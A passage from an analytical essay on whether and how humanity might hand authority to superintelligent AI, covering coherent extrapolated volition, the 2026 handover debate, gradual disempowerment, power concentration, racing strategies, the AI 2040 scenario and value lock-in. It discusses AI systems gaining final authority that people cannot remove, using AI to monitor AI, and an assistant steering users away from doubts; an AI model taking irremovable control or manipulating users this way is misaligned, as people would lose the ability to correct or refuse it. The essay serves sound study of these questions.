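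Yudkowsky wanted an AI to reason in a similar way about everyone alive. It would use people's minds, rather than their votes or stated opinions, to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would also predict how they would want it to make and interpret these predictions.

He expected many of the results to be unreliable and named three warning signs. Spread means the AI cannot predict where a person's thinking would end up. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict one another. Distance means the person would now struggle to understand what they would later want. When people disagreed, the AI would act only where their extrapolated wishes cohered. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone into one narrow future.

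Suppose the AI extrapolates the wishes of 1,000 people and protects them from an engineered plague because all of them would want that. If 600 would want humanity to become posthuman and 400 would not, it leaves them to decide for themselves. This looks much like Nozick's framework. But suppose 970 would want no more children to be born deaf, and 30 would want a next generation to sign with. Yudkowsky didn't specify what percentage would have to agree before the AI acts. If 95% is enough, the deaf man's way of life ends with him, but if the AI requires unanimity, a single person who would like to release the plague can stop it from protecting everyone else.

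The proposal's main strength is that the AI's builders do not install their own values. Yudkowsky hoped this would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. A devout believer and an atheist could both support the proposal, since each expects that better-informed people would agree with them. But at least one of them is wrong, and would find out only when it was too late to object.

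The method of extrapolation can also determine the answer. Vera, the nurse who wanted to lose her capacity for regret, might endorse the operation if the AI imagined her living without regret before thinking about it, but reject it if the AI imagined her thinking first. Both versions of Vera know more than she does now. The facts about her mind do not show which version should speak for her, so whoever designs the procedure has to choose.

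Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that there is anything to extrapolate, because he thinks every person and every group is a coalition of wills struggling for control, with no single volition to hand over. In his view, the struggle is often productive, and "a permanent peace means permanent losers". His argument overstates the case against Yudkowsky, who expected muddle and wanted the AI to hold back where it found any. But if Zhou is right about how deep the conflicts go, the AI would hold back on nearly everything that matters.

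Fred can open box B and see the diamond, but people could not check an extrapolation that way when the distance was large, because by definition they would not understand it. One commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040* suggests fixing this by having the AI ask what people's future selves would do if they were trying to help their present selves, and act only where many simulated futures agreed. A more modest suggestion there is that the AI only warn people whenever they would certainly come to wish it had. This would preserve the right to refuse, but the AI could not stop a plague.

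Coherent Extrapolated Volition avoids imposing the programmers' idea of a good life, and is much better than a designed utopia in that respect. But it still subjects everyone to one procedure, and a person who rejects the result cannot appeal. Yudkowsky considered letting a human judge veto the predicted outcome. That might prevent a disaster anyone would recognise, but it would not help the deaf man unless he had his own veto.

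Yudkowsky came to regard the paper as obsolete soon after he wrote it, and nobody knows how to build such a system. He is now much more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Any proposal to let an AI arrange the future, including his own, has to assume that somebody solves this problem first.

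### The handover debate

Scott Alexander, who invented the Archipelago, defended handover, the transfer of final authority over society's direction from humans to AI, in an October 2026 essay called "Against Against Handover". According to *AI*, a newsletter post about the dispute by Michael Parekh (2026), Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects successionism. Supporters of handover want people to keep putting human interests first, but think that aligned AIs, which reliably pursue the goals people meant them to have, might serve those interests best if they were in control.

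On this view, government is a service, and people may automate it if a machine provides it better. Alexander describes five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) understands him to favour the last. She quotes him as saying that once people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was aligned, he would prefer to let it decide where it and humanity should go.

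Most of the argument's strength comes from that condition. An AI that cared about people in the right way would presumably respect their wish to run their own lives, and they would have little to fear from it. But Teslo asks how anyone could determine that an AI was so benevolent. People would have to judge an intelligence much greater than their own, partly by what it told them, and AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters when it can write faster and at greater length. Approval after the handover would be no better as evidence, because the AI would by then have shaped the people who approved of it. Vera's contentment a year after her operation would be poor evidence for the same reason.

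In an essay published on 11 November, the scientist and writer Teslo objects to a superintelligent AI deciding humanity's future, even if the AI is benevolent. One person who builds AI at a large company told her that he expected a benevolent machine to rule everyone permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more. Teslo thinks people would then live comfortably in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to such rule.

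A supporter of handover could answer that nobody consented to the government they were born under either. But citizens of a democracy can remove a government they never chose, and they could not remove an AI whose authority was final. Even if a large majority approved the handover in a referendum, it would bind people who voted against it and people not yet born. Mill considered a similar question, whether a person may sell himself into slavery, and held that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Teslo's objection is stronger in this form because it applies even to an AI that governs well and that most people like.

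Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handover is a bad outcome, but he finds every alternative he knows of either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak accepts that this plan will fail on the present course. It would need a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

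Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, on why human control is hard to keep. Roon argues that over recent decades, the organisations that gave machines the most control have done best. Suppose two shipping companies use equally good AI, but one lets it reroute vessels at once while the other waits a day for a manager's approval. If the AI is nearly always right, waiting costs the second company money and prevents few mistakes. That company will tend to drop the approval step, even if everyone who works there opposes handing control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for this process, in which people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

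### What the companies say they want

On 25 November the dispute reached the heads of the AI companies. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, written for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that his 2024 essay had sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. She noted that he had also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

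Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He thought the report had confused letting AI govern with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its reporting. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

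His rival Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and another rival, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". All three men reject a handover in public, but Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extraordinarily common for people who work on AI safety to expect one.

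Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is sound. It is easy to apply to a self-driving car, because the owner can sell it and a parliament can ban it. An AI that distributed the income everyone lived on would be a harder case, because the people who might want to stop it would depend on it for food. If they could no longer take the decision back, they would have handed over authority rather than delegated a task. The executives say what they hope for but give few details about how people would keep that ability. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control as commercial and political positioning without changing what they build.

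In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic reasons that people who grabbed power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. It wants Claude to refuse in the same way.

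This commitment directly addresses the worry that AI will leave people without the leverage that nurses have when they strike or soldiers have when they disobey orders. But a company can retrain its model to stop refusing, which a general cannot do to his soldiers. The commitment would be easier to trust if outsiders could inspect the training and check that the model still refuses.

### A world of many AIs

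In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that people will be safer if almost everyone has access to powerful AI. In the future he opposes, the most trustworthy builders win the AI race and create a single, perfectly designed system. He prefers a messy world of competing systems, in which people and institutions check one another. He expects accidents and malicious uses in that world, but he thinks supporters of a single system have the burden of proof, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while their case depends on hypothetical dangers.

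Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's post, replied that diversity is not always good, and asked him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how the risk in such a world compares with the risk from a singleton. Suppose 200 groups could each use AI to make a plague that kills most people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing it in any year. The chance that at least one does is about 2% a year and 63% over fifty years. If AI also improves vaccines and air filters enough to stop nine attempts in ten, the fifty-year figure falls to about 10%. Someone who thinks a singleton has a 30% chance of turning out badly should therefore prefer it to Naam's world only if these defences are missing.

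Naam's appeal to history is weaker than it looks, because the printing press and the mobile phone never gave one user the power to kill everybody. It is still a good argument against trusting a singleton, but it doesn't show whether defence will keep up with attack.

Power may also become concentrated. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power by its nature, because human labour soon loses its value and whoever can spend the most on computing can buy the most thinking. A small difference in growth rates would be enough. If two countries' economies started equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years.

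*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend, there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, which is lower mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The numbers combine guesses with a simple model built on further guesses, so the ranking of the dangers is more useful than the total.

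If governments are the main danger, splitting AI among companies will not be enough. *Liberty by Design* proposes giving legislatures and courts their own AI to check an executive that also uses it. A parliamentary committee that now reads a hundred documents about a secret programme might then examine a million. The committee would still need the right to see the documents, and ministers would still have to obey it when it found a problem.

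### Racing ahead for good ends

Many people at AI companies believe that the race will go on whatever they do, and that someone careful should win it. Alexander has defended a version of this view, which he calls Plan C. Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously would widen their lead as much as they can, pause just before their AI becomes dangerous, use the time to make it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. He contrasted this with the advice that worried employees should resign and tell the public why.

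Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C amounts to the openly domineering wish to beat everyone else, because both lead people who consider themselves good to try to get the dangerous technology first. He argues against it with Alexander's own earlier advice to rely on methods that work better for those who are right, such as reasoned debate, and to distrust methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing works equally well for anyone. If five groups each believe that only they can be trusted, all five will follow Plan C, though at most one of them can be right.

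Alexander could fairly reply that a careful engineer who resigns may only leave the work to someone more reckless. The strength of that reply depends on how much a lead would help, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any company will have much of one. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that making a superintelligence share human values would take more than three months and probably more than a year (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If he is right, Plan C would give even well-intentioned people too little time. Buterin's criticism also applies to any group that wants to build a singleton for everyone's benefit, whatever procedure it promises to follow afterwards.

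### A slower race and a later handover

*AI 2040* describes how governments might end the race instead of trying to win it. The AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They track nearly all the world's advanced computer chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Companies must publish their AI research, so dozens of them in several countries catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses development when AI is about as capable as the top human experts, and huge numbers of these systems work on alignment before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

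Kokotajlo says the deal should also be reversible. By 2035 the world would have far more computing power than in 2029, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be faster than the old one. The two sides would therefore destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it failed, which gives both a reason to keep it. The forecasters give something like this a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

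For about a decade, this plan would greatly help anyone who wants many possible futures. No company or country would be far ahead, and the public would know what values each company was training into its AI. But people would also be losing their leverage as workers. By 2036 or 2037, only about 8% of Americans would have jobs, and the rest would live on a government dividend. They would have plenty of money, but they couldn't go on strike to resist a modification they didn't want.

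The forecasters do not reject handover, and the scenario leads up to one. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives his own account of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, people give them what he calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. A president would still run the country day to day, but if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. He wants this because delay can't last forever. Treaties collapse, a country could make progress with hidden chips, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on modest equipment.

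The scenario becomes much more speculative after superintelligence arrives. People receive tradable claims on resources in space, under universal rules such as a ban on slavery and torture. When a reader questioned whether anyone could define such rules, one of the writers replied on the Alignment Forum that sufficiently wise AIs might solve nearly all these problems, and that in practice people should mostly be handing decisions over to them by then. So although the plan spreads power widely in the 2030s, it ultimately relies on the same trust in AI that Alexander asks for.

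*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* also criticizes the tradable claims, comparing them to the vouchers that ordinary Russians received for state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. The paper warns that ownership of galaxies could become concentrated in the same way, and that people who sold their claims could lose years of life, since a mind with a thousand times the energy could last about a thousand times as long. One remedy would be to forbid people to sell their share. Leaving most of space unassigned seems better, because later generations could correct the first division and nobody today would need to know what a fair share of a galaxy is.

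### How values could become permanent

Dynasties end because rulers die, heirs disagree with their parents, officials stop obeying and neighbours invade. Lock-in, where nobody can change a set of values or institutions any more, has therefore been rare and never complete. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. An AI that enforces a constitution need not age or retire, and it can do the work of the officials who might have disobeyed. If it controls the whole world, there are no neighbours to invade it.

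A superintelligent AI could also protect its own instructions from decay, whereas a king has no comparable way to ensure that his great-grandchildren share his religion. Suppose an AI keeps eleven copies of a constitution and compares them once a year, replacing any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error in a given year, an error would survive only if six or more went wrong in the same year, which would happen about once in two billion years.

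The same method preserves mistakes equally well. If the constitution classes digital minds as property, or gives deaf people no say over whether there will be more of them, all eleven copies contain that rule from the start. MacAskill's case for keeping options open is strongest here, because people who noticed the error later could not correct it.

Lock-in can happen without a world ruler. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter imagines religious believers who each tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful. The assistant might steer them away from doubts for the rest of a very long life. Neighbours would copy them to prove their own devotion, and whole communities could stop changing without being forced. Another commenter expects few people to choose this and doubts that any dogma would stay the same for more than a few thousand years, since beliefs have always drifted. That is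 a reasonable view of beliefs passed on by ordinary means, but it is less reassuring when believers have assistants meant to stop the drift.

### An enforcer strong enough to protect everyone

Someone has to stop these believers from giving their children the same assistant, and stop one community from conquering the others. In Alexander's Archipelago, UniGov does this, and it has enough force to end every way of life it protects. Human enforcers provide some safety because soldiers may refuse an order, but a superintelligent enforcer might have no soldiers.

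One response is a limited guardian, an AI that enforces a few rules and leaves everything else alone. It might prevent war, forced modification and the imprisonment of anyone who wants to leave. Alexander's sovereignty layer is a guardian of this type. He calls it the "Night Watchman", the traditional name for the kind of state Nozick defended, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud.

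Turkey shows how such a role can grow. Its army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and it removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980. It returned power to civilians within about three years each time, but the officers decided for themselves when the republic was in danger and supervised the drafting of a new constitution after both coups. An AI guardian might not share the officers' ambitions, but it would still have to interpret its rules. For example, it would have to decide whether a ban on forced modification covers an island whose newcomers accept an implant that removes the wish to leave. Allowing the implant may leave the islanders there for good, while forbidding it may require the guardian to consider whether the ban also covers monasteries, which can weaken the wish to leave without an implant.

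Instead of letting a superintelligent AI decide, people could divide power among many AIs and governments, or delay superintelligence while they work out what they want. All three arrangements can be compared by asking whether people can refuse what others want for them, whether they can reverse errors, and how long the arrangement would last.

| | Can people refuse? | Can they reverse errors? | Does it last? |
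| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited guardian | Yes, if the guardian reads its rules as they do | Errors in ordinary policy, but probably not errors in the guardian | Possibly for ever |
| Divided power | Often, by turning to a rival power | Usually, unless the error kills nearly everyone | Until one power pulls far ahead |
| Delay | About as well as now, while institutions still need people | Yes | Perhaps a decade or two |

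The guardian's durability is an advantage only if its builders made no serious mistake. Someone who is 90% sure of the design accepts a 10% chance of an error that no later generation can correct. With divided power, the deaf man could move to a country that pays for interpreters, and other countries could see how well that worked. But the powers would compete, and if they all found enhanced citizens more useful, he might have nowhere to go, even though no single power ruled the world.

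Delay does best on the first two tests, because it leaves people with roughly the institutions they already know how to change. It does less well on the third, because a treaty may not last. If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten years and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. Alexander concludes that people should use the time to prepare a handover. They could also use it to strengthen courts, build defences against plagues and find out whether power can stay divided, which would leave more choices open when the delay ended.

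*How to Make the Future Better*, an essay in a Forethought series, gives a reason to be wary of trusting a friendly democracy instead of an AI. Even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies, so it would be risky to let one of them dominate the rest. The essay's proposals include building AI through a multilateral project and making any new global governance explicitly temporary.

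A guardian could be temporary too. Like Vera's two-year implant, its authority might lapse unless renewed, in this case by a vote every twenty years. The vote would only matter if the guardian stayed out of the debate and people could enforce a decision against it. People would also have to get through the months when it was switched off, and a government that wanted to conquer its neighbours would know the date twenty years in advance.
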